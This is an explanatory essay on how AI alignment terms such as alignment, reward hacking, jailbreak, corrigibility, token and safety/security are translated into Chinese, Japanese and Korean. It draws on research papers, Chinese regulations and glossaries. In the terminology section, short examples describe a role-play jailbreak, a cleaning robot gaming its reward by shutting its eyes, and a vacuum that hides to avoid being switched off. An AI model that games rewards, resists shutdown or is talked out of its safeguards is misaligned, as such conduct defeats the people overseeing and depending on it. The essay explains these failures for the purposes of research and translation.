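# How AI alignment terms change meaning in Chinese, Japanese and Korean

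## The English terms and how a language takes in a foreign technical word

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make the goals and behaviour of AI systems match what people intend or value. Its founders wrote mostly in English and built much of their vocabulary from existing English words, such as *alignment*, *hacking*, *jailbreak* and *corrigible*. Researchers, translators, standards bodies and lawmakers in China, Japan and Korea have since had to find renderings of these terms in their own languages. A rendering may match the English term closely, or it may cover more or fewer cases, suggest a different cause when something goes wrong, or carry associations that the English term lacks. Judging how well a rendering matches requires a clear English meaning to compare it with, and the meanings of the English terms are not fully settled.

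### Four English terms

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. If a navigation app sends lorries past a primary school to save two minutes, it has followed its programming but is still slightly misaligned, because nobody in the town wanted the lorries there.

The longer phrase "value alignment" came first. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a thread on the web forum LessWrong, traces it to a little-cited 2002 conference paper by Shapiro and Shachter, and then to a November 2014 essay by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Writing for the website Edge, Russell called research on value alignment "well worth pursuing" and gave household robots and self-driving cars as the more immediate reason. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small research group in California, used "aligning" in the title of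 a technical agenda in 2014. It is unclear who suggested the word. Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalls in *When was the term AI alignment coined* that Russell proposed it to the institute that year, but another contributor to the same thread asked Russell in person, and he said he had not coined it. Both could be true if Russell passed on a term he had not invented. The word had reached the science press by April 2015, when Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* described Russell as wanting machines to "remain aligned with human values". According to *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, the term took off in 2018, when a newsletter and a research forum both adopted "alignment" as their label.

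Over time, "value alignment" was shortened to "alignment," which doesn't specify what the system should align with. A translator has to supply that object if the target language needs one.

Reward hacking happens when a system scores highly on the reward its designers gave it but fails at what they meant the reward to measure. Call-centre staff who are paid by the number of calls they finish, for example, have a reason to hang up early. The term was in print by June 2016, when Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as one of five practical research problems. Their example is an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and therefore shuts its eyes. The robot doesn't break into anything, although the English term contains the word "hacking". They present the problem as a generalisation of "wireheading", an older name for an agent tampering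 with the source of its own reward, and class it as an accident, meaning unintended harm that can come from poor design. From the agent's point of view, they write, the flaw is "not a bug, but simply how the environment works".

In AI, a jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a user might ask a chatbot for instructions it refuses to give, then get them by asking it to play a character who has no rules. Merriam-Webster dates the noun *jailbreak*, meaning a forcible escape from jail, to 1910. It dates the verb, meaning to remove built-in limits from a phone or other device, to 2007, the year of the first iPhone. The verb's definition still covers only devices, but one of the recent example sentences beneath it, from November 2025, is about jailbreaking AI with poems. The online dictionary ozdic lists prison, phone and language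 model senses, in that order. It defines the last as a prompt that frees a model "from its ethical restrictions" and illustrates it with a quotation about ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

Corrigibility is a system's disposition not to resist being corrected, changed or shut down. A robot vacuum cleaner is corrigible if it stops when its owner reaches for the switch, but not if it has learned to stay under the sofa because stopping lowers its score. English has long had the adjective "corrigible", meaning able to be corrected or reformed. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, suggested the word as a technical name in May 2014, and MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced it publicly that October. MIRI calls a system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist.

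Other researchers have since used "corrigibility" differently. In *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), it requires an agent to follow a human overseer's instructions without improperly influencing the overseer. An assistant that lets engineers switch it off but ignores their everyday requests would arguably be corrigible by MIRI's definition but not by this one. A claim that a Chinese or Korean rendering departs from "the English meaning" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which English definition is meant.

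### Four ways to take in a foreign word

The word *token* is a good example because people in East Asia have tried nearly every way of adopting it. In AI, a token is the smallest unit of text or other data that a language model processes, often a word or part of one. Non-specialists now use the term too. *'Token' tops magazine's buzzwords list for 2026* (2026) reports that the Shanghai language magazine Yaowenjiaozi ranked it first among the year's ten most popular Chinese buzzwords, five of which related to AI.

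A calque translates the parts of the foreign term one by one. Chinese 大语言模型 (dà yǔyán móxíng, "large language model") translates each English word in order. Terms also commonly mix translation with copied sound. The Japanese equivalent, 大規模言語モデル (daikibo gengo moderu, "large-scale language model"), translates "large" and "language" but copies the sound of "model".

*Token* has no parts to translate, so a translator who wants to convey its sense must describe what it refers to. Chinese officials settled on such a description in March 2026, 词元 (cíyuán, "word-unit"). The older coinage 电脑 (diànnǎo, "electric brain") likewise describes a computer, though the English word has no part meaning "electric" or "brain". Descriptive coinages like these resemble calques, but they give the coiner far more freedom, and so more room to add meanings that the English term lacks.

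A transliteration copies the sound of the foreign word. "Token" becomes トークン (tōkun) in Japanese and 토큰 (tokeun) in Korean, and the only literal translation of either is "token". The borrowed word can then take local grammar. For example, the Japanese version of *Token*, an entry in the software vendor Ultralytics' glossary, uses トークン化 (tōkun-ka, "token-isation"), in which an ordinary suffix turns the noun into the name of a process.

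Reuse gives an existing word a new meaning. Chinese engineers reused 令牌 (lìngpái, "command tablet"), the word for an object whose bearer carried someone's authority, to name the token that proves a user's right to log in. The reporter Liu (刘, 2026), in *从“Token”到“词元”，意味几何*, gives another example, 流量 (liúliàng, "flow volume"), a physics term that came to mean internet traffic and then the public attention a celebrity attracts. Reuse takes the least effort from the reader because the word is already familiar, but the word also keeps its earlier associations.

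Writers can also keep the English term, alone or in brackets. A Japanese glossary entry, UX DAYS TOKYO's *トークン*, uses three of the four methods in a few lines. The headword copies the English sound, the English "token" appears beneath it, and the definition opens with the calque for *large language model* followed by "LLM" in brackets. The Chinese version of the vendor's page, Ultralytics' *Token(令牌)*, keeps the English as the headword and puts the Chinese in brackets. In China, the use of untranslated English terms has drawn public complaints. People's Daily (人民日报), in *科技新词，如何在汉语中“安家”* (2026), described people reading about new technology as having to pass a 字母关 (zìmǔ guān, "letter barrier") of AI, LLM, Token, VR and AR.

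### Why Chinese leans on meaning

Each Chinese character stands for a syllable and nearly always for a meaning too. Ordinary Chinese text has no separate script for sound alone, so a writer who wants to copy a foreign sound has to use these characters, along with their meanings. Early Chinese names for the telephone included 德律风 (délǜfēng), which is a fair imitation of the English word but literally means "virtue-law-wind". 电话 (diànhuà, "electric speech") replaced it. Liu says this happened because 电话 suited the way Chinese builds words and matched what the public could grasp about the telephone, which was that people used electricity to talk across a distance.

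A journalist gave that explanation after the event, and it makes the outcome look more inevitable than it was. Chinese writers tend to translate foreign terms by meaning, but no rule requires it, and Chinese has kept some sound copies, including 比特 (bǐtè, literally "compare-special") for the computing *bit*. *Laser* has both a translation, 激光 (jīguāng, "stimulated light"), and a sound copy, 镭射 (léishè, "radium-shoot"), which could mislead a reader who took it literally, since a laser needs no radium.

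Chinese characters carry meaning as well as sound, so it is hard to copy only the sound of a foreign word. In a joke from 2026, some Chinese internet users write *token* as 偷啃 (tōukěn, "steal-gnaw"), which sounds fairly close to the English. Besthub.dev's *Why “偷啃” Is the Perfect Chinese Translation for AI “Token”* half-jokingly defends the choice, arguing that people who pay for AI by the token feel something nibbling at their money, though the site is a weak source. The joke wouldn't work in katakana, which represents only sound.

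Katakana, the Japanese script used for most foreign words, and Hangul, the Korean alphabet, both record sounds. A Japanese or Korean translator can therefore borrow an English term at once, without first deciding what it ought to mean. But a reader who meets トークン or 토큰 ("token") for the first time learns nothing from the word itself and needs either a definition or some knowledge of English. Translators can usually translate an alignment term by meaning instead, because both languages also have many words made from Chinese roots. *Telephone*, for example, is 電話 (denwa) in Japanese and 전화 (jeonhwa) in Korean, the same "electric speech" as in Chinese.

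### Three kinds of shift, and the evidence for each

A rendering can name a wider or narrower set of things than the English term. The Chinese word 词元, for "token", is an example. China's national terminology committee released it for trial use on 25 March 2026, in a notice whose title limits it to artificial intelligence (cited in Li (李) and Wu (吴) (2026), *智能时代的词元经济范式*). Liu also kept it for language models, and used 令牌 for the login token and 代币 (dàibì, "substitute coin") for the blockchain token. Within months, a Huanqiu (环球网) news item warning of token scams, *低价套餐、诱导投资……“词元”热潮下这些安全风险要警惕*, explained 词元 as a "temporary identity card" for logging in to platforms, as a digital voucher such as an e-ticket or a game skin, and as the thing that AI services use up. The word had come to cover nearly every sense of "token", including those for which Chinese already had names.

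Evidence for a shift in scope is fairly easy to find. It is enough to compare a text's definition of the term, or its list of what counts as an instance, with the same from an English text. The Huanqiu item proves that one newsroom used the word in a broad sense, but it would take many more texts to show that Chinese speakers in general do.

A translation can also change who or what a term seems to hold responsible. This happened to *jailbreak* within English. An inmate breaks out of a prison, whereas a phone's owner does the breaking. With a language model, the user writes the prompt, but the dictionary wording about "freeing" the model makes it sound something like a prisoner again. The joke name 偷啃 for *token* contains the character for "steal", which suggests a thief where there is only a unit of measurement. The change could mislead readers more seriously with *reward hacking*. Amodei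 and colleagues trace that failure to the objective a designer wrote, but a translation built on a word for breaking into computers could send a reader looking for an intruder.

Taking a word apart in this way can only suggest who or what is being held responsible. Parallel text, the same document published in two languages, is better evidence because the facts stay the same and only the wording changes. Readers can compare the subject of the verb, the causes listed, and whether the event is classed as an attack or a fault. The two Ultralytics pages are a weak pair because the Chinese one has English prose under its heading, so only the headings can be compared. The Chinese word in the heading's brackets is 令牌, which Liu reserves for authorisation, and the choice may only reflect hasty localisation. A law or standard is much better evidence if its issuing body endorses both versions.

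Lastly, a rendering can shift a term's associations through older uses of its parts. Liu associates the 元 of 词元 with philosophy and quotes a line from the *Yijing*, the ancient book of divination, that praises 元 as the chief of goods. Zhang (张) and Zhang (张) (2025), in *老子哲学与"道元"*, went further and proposed 道元 (dàoyuán, "Way-unit") for *token*, deliberately likening the way tokens arise to Laozi's saying that the Way gives birth to one, one to two, two to three, and three to all things. An ordinary reader of 词元 may not think of the *Yijing*, because the same character appears in 单元 (dānyuán, "unit") and is the name of the Chinese currency.

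Dictionaries and old texts can show that an association is available to readers, but not that readers make it or that it changes their opinions. Public argument in China tends to treat these as the same thing. A People's Daily Online commentary of August 2026, summarised by the news agency 香港中通社 (2026) in *中國官媒：用“Token”還是“詞元”事關科技話語權*, objects that imported terms such as Token, Agent and LLM lack the unity of form, sound and meaning that Chinese words have. It also asserts that language shapes thought and that borrowed terms will confine Chinese science to other people's frameworks. That may be right, but the summary gives no evidence from readers. Getting such evidence would require a study in which two groups read the same account of a failure with one word changed, and then say what went wrong and who should fix it.

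## Alignment

Chinese researchers usually write *alignment* as 对齐 (duìqí, "match-level"), Japanese researchers as アライメント (araimento, a copy of the English sound) and Korean researchers as 정렬 (jeongnyeol, "orderly rows"). Before AI researchers borrowed them, these words were already in ordinary use for, respectively, lining up text in word processors, adjusting wheels in garages and sorting data in spreadsheets. None has a moral meaning of its own. When a text treats alignment as a moral or political matter, that meaning usually comes from a nearby word, such as "value".

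### Older uses of the words

In a Chinese word processor, 左对齐 (zuǒ duìqí, "left match-level") aligns every line of text with the left margin. Office workers use the same verb for people. A manager who asks a team to 对齐一下 (duìqí yīxià, "align a bit") wants everyone to understand the plan the same way. The phrase 对齐颗粒度 (duìqí kēlìdù, "align the granularity"), meaning to agree on the level of detail, has become a common joke about tech-company jargon. Because people can align with a bad plan, the office sense is closer to following someone's intent than to being good.

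对齐 also has a technical sense in machine translation, where it means matching up text in two languages. Xiong (2023) warns in *Large Language Model Alignment*, a Chinese-language survey from Tianjin University, that 对齐 alone is easy to confuse with this sense. Xiong also objects that 价值对齐 (jiàzhí duìqí, "value alignment") specifies what to match but not the field of research, and that 人机对齐 (rén-jī duìqí, "human-machine alignment") leaves unclear whether the machine should adapt to the human or the human to the machine. Xiong settles on AI对齐, with the English abbreviation in front.

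Sun and Wang's *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm* has since taken up this unclear direction. It describes 逆向价值对齐 (nìxiàng jiàzhí duìqí, "reverse value alignment"), in which values flow from AI systems to people. Sun and Wang expect this to involve deception about values and a surrender of sovereignty, and to end in "reverse colonisation". English allows the same play on words, since two things can align with each other.

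An English reader may also find a political connotation in "alignment" that the Chinese term, 对齐 (duìqí), lacks. The Communist Party tells its members to 看齐 (kànqí, "look-level"), a drill term for soldiers who straighten a rank by looking along it. Official English translations have rendered this as keeping "in alignment" with the central leadership. English thus uses "alignment" for both 看齐 and 对齐, the word-processing term that AI researchers adopted. A Chinese reader could still connect the two words because they share the character 齐.

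정렬 (jeongnyeol), a Korean term for AI alignment, is also the ordinary word for sorting, as in the spreadsheet command 오름차순 정렬 (oreumchasun jeongnyeol, "ascending-order sorting"). Sorting needs only a list and a rule, whereas alignment needs something outside the system for it to match, so a Korean newcomer could picture AI alignment as tidying the system up. Koreans also use 정렬 for lining text up against a margin, which is closer to the AI meaning because the text has to match something outside itself. Writers who want to avoid both associations can use the transliteration 얼라인먼트 (eollainmeonteu), which drivers know from wheel alignment.

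Japanese has two spellings, アライメント and アラインメント (arainmento), which differ only in whether the writer keeps the *n* of *align*. Either may remind a driver of wheel alignment and a biologist of DNA sequences laid side by side. They rarely suggest page layout, because word processors use a native word, 揃え (soroe, "evening-up"), for aligning text to margins. A newcomer would understand more from the rarer rendering 整合 (seigō, "orderly fit"), which is familiar from 整合性 (seigōsei, "consistency"). It could mislead a Chinese colleague, though, because in Chinese the same characters, read zhěnghé, mean merging or integrating, as when two companies combine their departments.

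### What Chinese surveys want AI to match

*Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment*, a survey from Peking University (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), defines alignment as making AI behaviour consistent with 人类的意图和价值观 (rénlèi de yìtú hé jiàzhíguān, "human intentions and values"). The English abstract also includes both intentions and values, so the definition did not change between the languages.

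Ji and colleagues then set four goals for an aligned system:

- 鲁棒性 (lǔbàngxìng, "robustness"): it keeps to the right goals in unfamiliar conditions and under attack. The first two characters copy the sound of "robust" and literally mean "rash" and "stick".
- 可解释性 (kějiěshìxìng, "interpretability"): people can understand its internal reasoning.
- 可控性 (kěkòngxìng, "controllability"): people can always supervise it and correct its errors in time.
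- 道德性 (dàodéxìng, "ethicality"): its decisions uphold human norms and values.

Only ethicality is about being good. A letting agent's chatbot that helped word an advertisement to put off tenants of one ethnic group could still be reliable, transparent and obedient, and would fail only on ethicality.

Ji and colleagues also use 价值对齐 (value alignment) more narrowly than 对齐. They write that people's preferences can be morally neutral, as when someone wants a task done as intended, whereas value alignment adds moral and ethical considerations. To identify shared values, they draw on social psychology, including surveys in 20 countries from which Shalom Schwartz derived ten values that people recognise across cultures. They concede that cultures may differ greatly, which makes choosing what to align with a major challenge.

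Xiong describes alignment in more strongly moral terms, pairing a system's capability with 智 (zhì, "intelligence") and its value alignment with 善 (shàn, "goodness"). The abstract is in both Chinese and English, and the two versions differ slightly. In the Chinese, the development of general intelligence must 智善结合 (zhì-shàn jiéhé, "combine intelligence and goodness"), where the English has "a deep coupling between capability and alignment". Both versions put "goodness" in brackets after "value alignment" in the next sentence, so English readers meet the idea only as a gloss on a technical term, whereas the Chinese argument uses the moral word from the start.

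Xiong's actual definition is more technical. An AI system is aligned if the goal its designers train it for and the goal it has come to pursue internally are both consistent with human values. Xiong prefers this to a well-known English definition by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, under which A is aligned with H if A is trying to do what H wants. Xiong considers Christiano's wording too broad because any AI system could be regarded as trying to do what people want, while the field is concerned with highly capable ones. Replacing "wants" with "values" does not obviously address this objection, which is about which systems the definition covers.

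Xiong admits that the new definition is imprecise because it leaves "human values" undefined, and asks whether they should be the values of all humanity or of particular countries and cultures. Chatbot developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Xiong describes the target of this training as human values, intentions and the like, so the survey includes intent here even though it equates alignment with goodness elsewhere.

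*Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models* (Yi and Xie, 2023), an article from Microsoft Research Asia, uses the phrase 道德价值观对齐 (dàodé jiàzhíguān duìqí, "moral-values alignment") in its Chinese title. It defines 对齐 alone more broadly, as controlling AI so that it conforms to people's intentions, goals, preferences and moral principles. Adding 道德 ("moral") narrows the term to the last of these.

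To decide which moral principles AI should follow, Yi and Xie adapt Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that one should act only on principles one could will everyone to follow. In their version, an AI system may act only on principles that people could want all AI systems to follow, and it must treat people as ends, never merely as means. They then propose a score for any candidate principle *c*:

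π(c) = Σᵢ Σⱼ P(S₁ | F₁, F₂, aⱼ; Mᵢ) × P(S₂ | F₁, F₂, aⱼ; Mᵢ)

F₁ and F₂ are the two adapted Kantian rules, Mᵢ is a model and aⱼ is a task. S₁ is a catastrophic breakdown that follows from adopting the principle, and S₂ is a violation of most people's free will. The principle passes if the total is close to zero. Because the formula multiplies the probabilities, a principle certain to cause a catastrophe would still pass if it violated nobody's will, which Yi and Xie can hardly have intended. They suggest estimating the numbers through social simulations, but argue their own examples informally. For instance, they say that if AI systems were allowed to lie, people would stop trusting them and eventually stop using them. Yi and Xie link this argument to the Confucian virtue 信 (xìn, "trustworthiness"), and the argument for fairness to 义 (yì, "righteousness").

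Yi and Xie also gave ten language models a psychological questionnaire about five foundations of moral judgement: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They asked each question three times and averaged the answers. Models with alignment training generally scored higher overall than those without it. But the newer trained models leaned heavily towards care and fairness, and they scored below LLaMA, which had no alignment training, on loyalty, authority and sanctity. A model can therefore count as aligned because of its training and still match a theory of human morality less well on three of the five foundations. Yi and Xie warn that the questionnaire is short and the results may not be robust.

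The moral emphasis has continued. *由“心”及“智”* (2025), by Jin and Liu of Beijing Normal University, calls AI价值观对齐 (AI jiàzhíguān duìqí, "AI values alignment") one of the core problems of AI safety. It looks for solutions in psychological theories of how people form values and make moral decisions.

### The "core socialist values" clause

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August. Article 4 requires providers and users of these services to uphold 社会主义核心价值观 (shèhuì zhǔyì héxīn jiàzhíguān, "core socialist values"). The same clause forbids them to generate content that is already illegal, including pornography, false information, ethnic hatred and incitement to subvert state power.

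The Chinese Communist Party's official list of core socialist values has twelve items. Prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony are values for the nation; freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law are for society; and patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness are for the individual. Many of these could appear in an ethics survey anywhere, though the Party interprets "democracy" very differently from how a European parliament would.

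The clause does not contain the word 对齐, and the duty it creates is different from alignment. The duty falls on the people who provide and use a service. The April 2023 draft applied it to the output instead. Under that draft, generated content should "embody" the values, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China seeks to regulate AI technology demands content reflect core socialist values* (2023). Neither version mentions the model's goals, and a company could meet much of the duty by filtering the model's output without changing the model. The measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a badly aligned model inside a laboratory, which would also worry an alignment researcher.

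Other parts of the measures reach further into development. Article 4 also requires effective steps to prevent discrimination in algorithm design, training data selection, and model generation and optimisation. Still, the concerns behind the rules are mostly about how services affect the public. An official question-and-answer sheet lists false information, infringements of personal data rights, data security and discrimination among the problems caused by generative AI.

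The research term and the legal clause both use the word 价值观 (jiàzhíguān, "view of values"). Yi and Xie, and Jin and Liu, use it in their terms for alignment, while others use the shorter 价值 (jiàzhí, "value"), which can also mean economic worth. 价值观 is the normal Chinese word for a person's values, so its use in a paper is not evidence that the paper is about the Party's list.

Some researchers explicitly base "value alignment" on China's twelve core socialist values. *C-VARC* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a project led from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, divides these into 50 narrower values and uses them as the framework for a collection of 257,609 short rules of behaviour. The researchers took about 71,000 candidate rules from two English-language collections, using a language model to filter out those that did not fit the framework. Most of the rest came from Chinese sources, including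 the newspaper People's Daily and the question-and-answer site Zhihu. Human reviewers then checked 36,000 rules and found 204 inconsistent with the framework.

### Obedience, goodness or compliance

If a user asks for a persuasive essay against one-party rule, a chatbot aligned with the user's intent would write it, but one built for compliance in China would probably refuse. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, CSET's English translation of a draft Chinese national standard, opens with a note that the standard mainly aims to stop content the Chinese Communist Party finds objectionable, including criticism of its monopoly on power. This is an outside reading, since CSET is a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington. What a morally good chatbot would do depends on whose morality it follows, which Xiong leaves open.

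On most subjects the three meanings are hard to tell apart, as experiments by Wu and colleagues illustrate. They gave seven models 170 scenarios on six sensitive themes. Each scenario offered an answer based on the researchers' Chinese framework, an answer based on a conflicting rule from one of the English-language collections, and a distractor. On average, the models chose the answer based on the Chinese framework 99.6% of the time on drugs and 95.7% on suicide, but only 57.1% on politics. On politics, the three Chinese models chose that answer 80% to 86% of the time, while the four American models ranged from 25% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 47% for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

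Almost any account of goodness would discourage drug abuse, so agreement on that topic cannot show which meaning a model has learned. The split on politics fits the idea that Chinese developers train for compliance, but other explanations are possible. Chinese models may have been trained on more Chinese text, and Wu and colleagues found that five Chinese annotators chose the framework's answers at least 87.5% of the time across all themes. One of the Chinese models, Qwen2.5, was also used to write the scenarios.

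In these sources, plain 对齐 usually covers both intent and values. Ji and colleagues use 价值对齐 for the moral part, although Xiong notes that many writers treat the two terms as interchangeable. Alignment also includes content compliance when a project names the official values as its target, as Wu and colleagues did in an English-language paper that used the phrase "value alignment".

Translation can also obscure the difference between morality and compliance. *From ChatGPT to DeepSeek* (Zheng 郑, 2026) discusses aligning the values of AI agents. Its Chinese title includes the phrase 规范进路 (guīfàn jìnlù, "normative approach"), which appears as "Standardized Approach" in the journal's English title. 规范 can refer to a moral norm, a technical standard or the act of regulating, so Chinese readers have to infer the intended meaning from the article.

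English usage is just as divided. *AI value alignment* (Larsen and Dignum, 2024), a World Economic Forum article, uses the phrase to mean acting on "shared human values and ethical principles". Dakara's *Aligned AI Proposals*, posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for researchers, distinguishes intent alignment from value alignment and counts either as a way of aligning AI. English-speaking developers also use "alignment" for training models to refuse what company policy forbids. This is a form of content compliance, but here the company sets the rules.

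Yi opened an English-language talk, *Value Compass Leaderboard*, by asking what researchers are "actually aligning this model with". Yi's possible answers were following instructions, satisfying preferences and reducing risks.

Yi and Xie themselves have used different definitions in the two languages. In their Chinese article, a formula measures alignment by how well a model's outputs satisfy a chosen list of values. With other co-authors they wrote an English survey, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Essence and Prospect*, which adopts Christiano's wording and puts it in mathematical terms. Let U_H(y) be how much a person H values an action y, and U_A(y) how much the AI system A values it. A is aligned with H if, for every pair of actions,

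U_H(y₁) > U_H(y₂) implies U_A(y₁) > U_A(y₂).

A is perfectly aligned with H if, whenever H prefers one action to another, A does too. This doesn't require H to be good. For example, a getaway driver who ranks every option the same way the bank robber does is perfectly aligned with the robber.

The difference in topic is enough to explain why Yi and Xie define alignment in terms of values in Chinese and preferences in English, so the language need not be the cause. The Chinese article is about ethics, whereas the English survey is about training methods. Wang and colleagues also call their subject "value alignment" and note that its goals range from instructions to values.

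### Japanese and Korean definitions

*AI alignment language*, by the Japanese researchers Tamori, Yoshizawa and Mogi (2024), defines alignment as a field that aims to make AI operate according to human ethics, values and goals. The researchers were designing a programming language in which developers could state those goals and ethical rules explicitly. Their definition is close to Yi and Xie's, although the Japanese term copies the sound of the English word and the Chinese term translates its meaning.

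In *AI Alignment as Legal Science*, the lawyer Yoshinori Okamoto argues that science and engineering cannot settle alignment by themselves, because alignment involves values and natural science is value-neutral. Okamoto concludes that alignment should be a branch of Japanese law. The keywords include 価値アライメント (kachi araimento, "value alignment") and 法的アライメント (hōteki araimento, "legal alignment"). As in the Chinese compounds, the added word specifies what the system should match. "Legal" here covers more than content compliance, since Okamoto is asking lawyers to help study the problem.

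The most distinctive Japanese definition comes from the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a non-profit. Its Japanese name, AIアライメントネットワーク (AI araimento nettowāku), copies the sound of the English throughout, as shown in the conference listing for a talk by Aoki, Takatsuki and Minegishi (2025). In a 2024 talk, *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan*, ALIGN's chair, Koichi Takahashi, described two scopes for the field. Narrow alignment means matching today's AI to the collective intent and values of its developers and users, while preventing harm and misuse. Broad alignment extends to more capable future systems and to society as a whole, and aims for a harmonious society of people and AI. Research on it would include governance and the social sciences as well as the training of individual models.

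Takahashi gave the talk in English and justified "harmonious" on the technical grounds that AI keeps evolving and does not operate in isolation, so the word may not be a Japanese cultural addition. Narrow alignment does not cover cases where two assistants each serve their own user faithfully but could still leave a town worse off, for instance by booking up every doctor's appointment in advance.

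ALIGN's more recent work continues in this direction. In the slides *AIアライメントの新たな地平* ("New horizons of AI alignment"), Hayashi (2025) looks ahead to a future in which people and AI cooperate. Hayashi also says bluntly that only the companies and governments trying to build human-level general AI seriously consider alignment, and that Japan lacks the capacity to build such AI.

On 1 January 2026 the AI Alignment Network opened an Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, based on a June 2025 manifesto. The manifesto's supporters hope that people and AI systems will live together "protecting each other's well-being". This goes beyond all the Chinese definitions above, because if AI systems have a well-being that people should protect, alignment no longer means only fitting the machine to the human. The direction of alignment, which Xiong found unclear in 人机对齐, is deliberately two-way here. However, the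 manifesto represents its supporters' views, and other Japanese institutions use the term more conventionally. For example, a bilingual page from Tohoku University's Society and AI Research Division gives AIアライメント/セーフティー研究 (AI araimento/sēfutī kenkyū) and "AI alignment/safety research" as equivalents.

Korean researchers have added public opinion as a target for alignment, distinct from a user's intent, moral goodness and the law. Wu and colleagues list KorNAT, a Korean benchmark from 2024, among the tests of value alignment in particular populations or nations. It compares models' answers on social questions with Koreans' survey responses, so a model could score well by sharing the majority's prejudices.

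## Safety and security: two English words, one Chinese word

Researchers usually count alignment as part of AI safety. English speakers distinguish "safety" from "security", though not always consistently, but the everyday Chinese word for both is 安全 (ānquán, "peace-whole"). Both seat belts and passwords provide 安全. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The change is lost in Chinese if a translator uses 安全 for both words, because both names become 人工智能安全研究所 (réngōng zhìnéng ānquán yánjiūsuǒ, "artificial intelligence anquan research institute").

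### What separates the two words

Safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security concerns the harm the surroundings may do to the system. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who study how engineers justify trust in critical systems, draw the distinction this way. *Not All anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026), a bilingual article from Wuhan University, adopts it for Chinese engineers. If a software bug makes a hospital drug pump deliver ten times the prescribed dose, the pump has a safety problem. If a thief copies patient records from the pump's memory, it has a security problem, even if every patient gets the right dose.

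Safety and security need different evidence. Safety engineers list hazards, trace each one back to the failures that could cause it, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for standards writers, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. Security engineers start by identifying what needs protecting and who might want it. They map the routes an attacker could take and then try to break in themselves. Failure rates help them less because attackers choose their way in deliberately.

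*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference between safety and security with a message *m* that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. Alice attaches a checksum, S = CRC(m), a short number that anyone can compute from the message by a public rule. Bob repeats the calculation on what he receives, and if the numbers differ, he knows that noise has changed the message. But an eavesdropper, Eve, could alter the message and attach a new checksum to match. To stop her, Alice needs S = MAC(m, k), a code that also depends on a key *k* that only she and Bob know. Testing the checksum on noisy messages, even a million of them, would not show Bob whether it would stop Eve.

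Zhao's main example is a self-driving car. Its developer presents a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car is safe enough, and claims that the car has a defence against every hazardous scenario the developer has identified. The car also downloads software updates and checks a digital signature on each one. An attacker who got round this check could install an update that changes a threshold in the car's perception system, such as how probable it must be that a shape is a pedestrian before the car brakes. Such an attack is a security threat, but it would also defeat the developer's safety claim.

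A reviewer who recognises the threat will ask for an analysis of likely attackers, proof that the signature check works, and controls on the software supply chain. Zhao worries that if the Chinese paperwork calls it only a 安全问题 (ānquán wèntí, "safety or security problem"), the reviewer may ask only whether the list of hazards was complete.

The example works only if "safety" includes harm that begins with an attack. Zhao's abstract describes safety as freedom from intolerable *non-adversarial* harm, under which the hacked update would arguably not count against the safety claim. The definition in Guide 51 doesn't have this limit, so it fits the example better.

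Lin and colleagues distinguish safety from security by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attacks. This usually agrees with Bloomfield and Rushby's formula, but not always. For example, a fraudster might use a chatbot that is working as its developer built it to write convincing letters to pensioners. Under the formula, this is a safety matter because the harm passes from the system to its surroundings. Lin and colleagues' distinction suggests it is a security matter because the fraudster intended the harm.

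English speakers also disagree about whether misuse belongs under safety or security. Lin and colleagues note that the 2025 International AI Safety Report includes malicious use under safety, while the renamed British institute treats criminal misuse as security. Zhao's glossary also puts resistance to misuse under security, despite the formula. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) objected that the institute's new focus neglects systems that fail without criminal misuse. It compared this to worrying about who the pilot is while ignoring the condition of the aeroplane. Even with two words, Chinese speakers would still need to decide where misuse belongs.

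### Managing with one word

Chinese writers often show which meaning they intend by adding another word. 功能安全 (gōngnéng ānquán, "function anquan") is functional safety, the engineering of systems that stay safe when parts fail. 信息安全 (xìnxī ānquán, "information anquan") is information security, and 网络安全 (wǎngluò ānquán, "network anquan") is cybersecurity.

This works less well for AI. 人工智能安全 (réngōng zhìnéng ānquán, "AI anquan") specifies the technology but not the danger, so it can mean AI safety, AI security or both. It does mark a field separate from older computing. *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, a 2026 report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, contrasts 人工智能安全 with traditional 网络安全 and 数据安全 (shùjù ānquán, "data anquan"). It describes the AI field's risks as more varied and its defences as less developed, but this contrast does not separate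 accidents from attacks.

A translator into English has to choose between "safety" and "security" for 安全, sometimes twice in one title. CSET translates the final title of the Chinese generative AI standard mentioned earlier in connection with political content as "Cybersecurity Technology - Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services". Both "security" and "safety" translate 安全 there. "Cybersecurity" is the established translation of 网络安全, but CSET chose "safety" over "security" for the other 安全.

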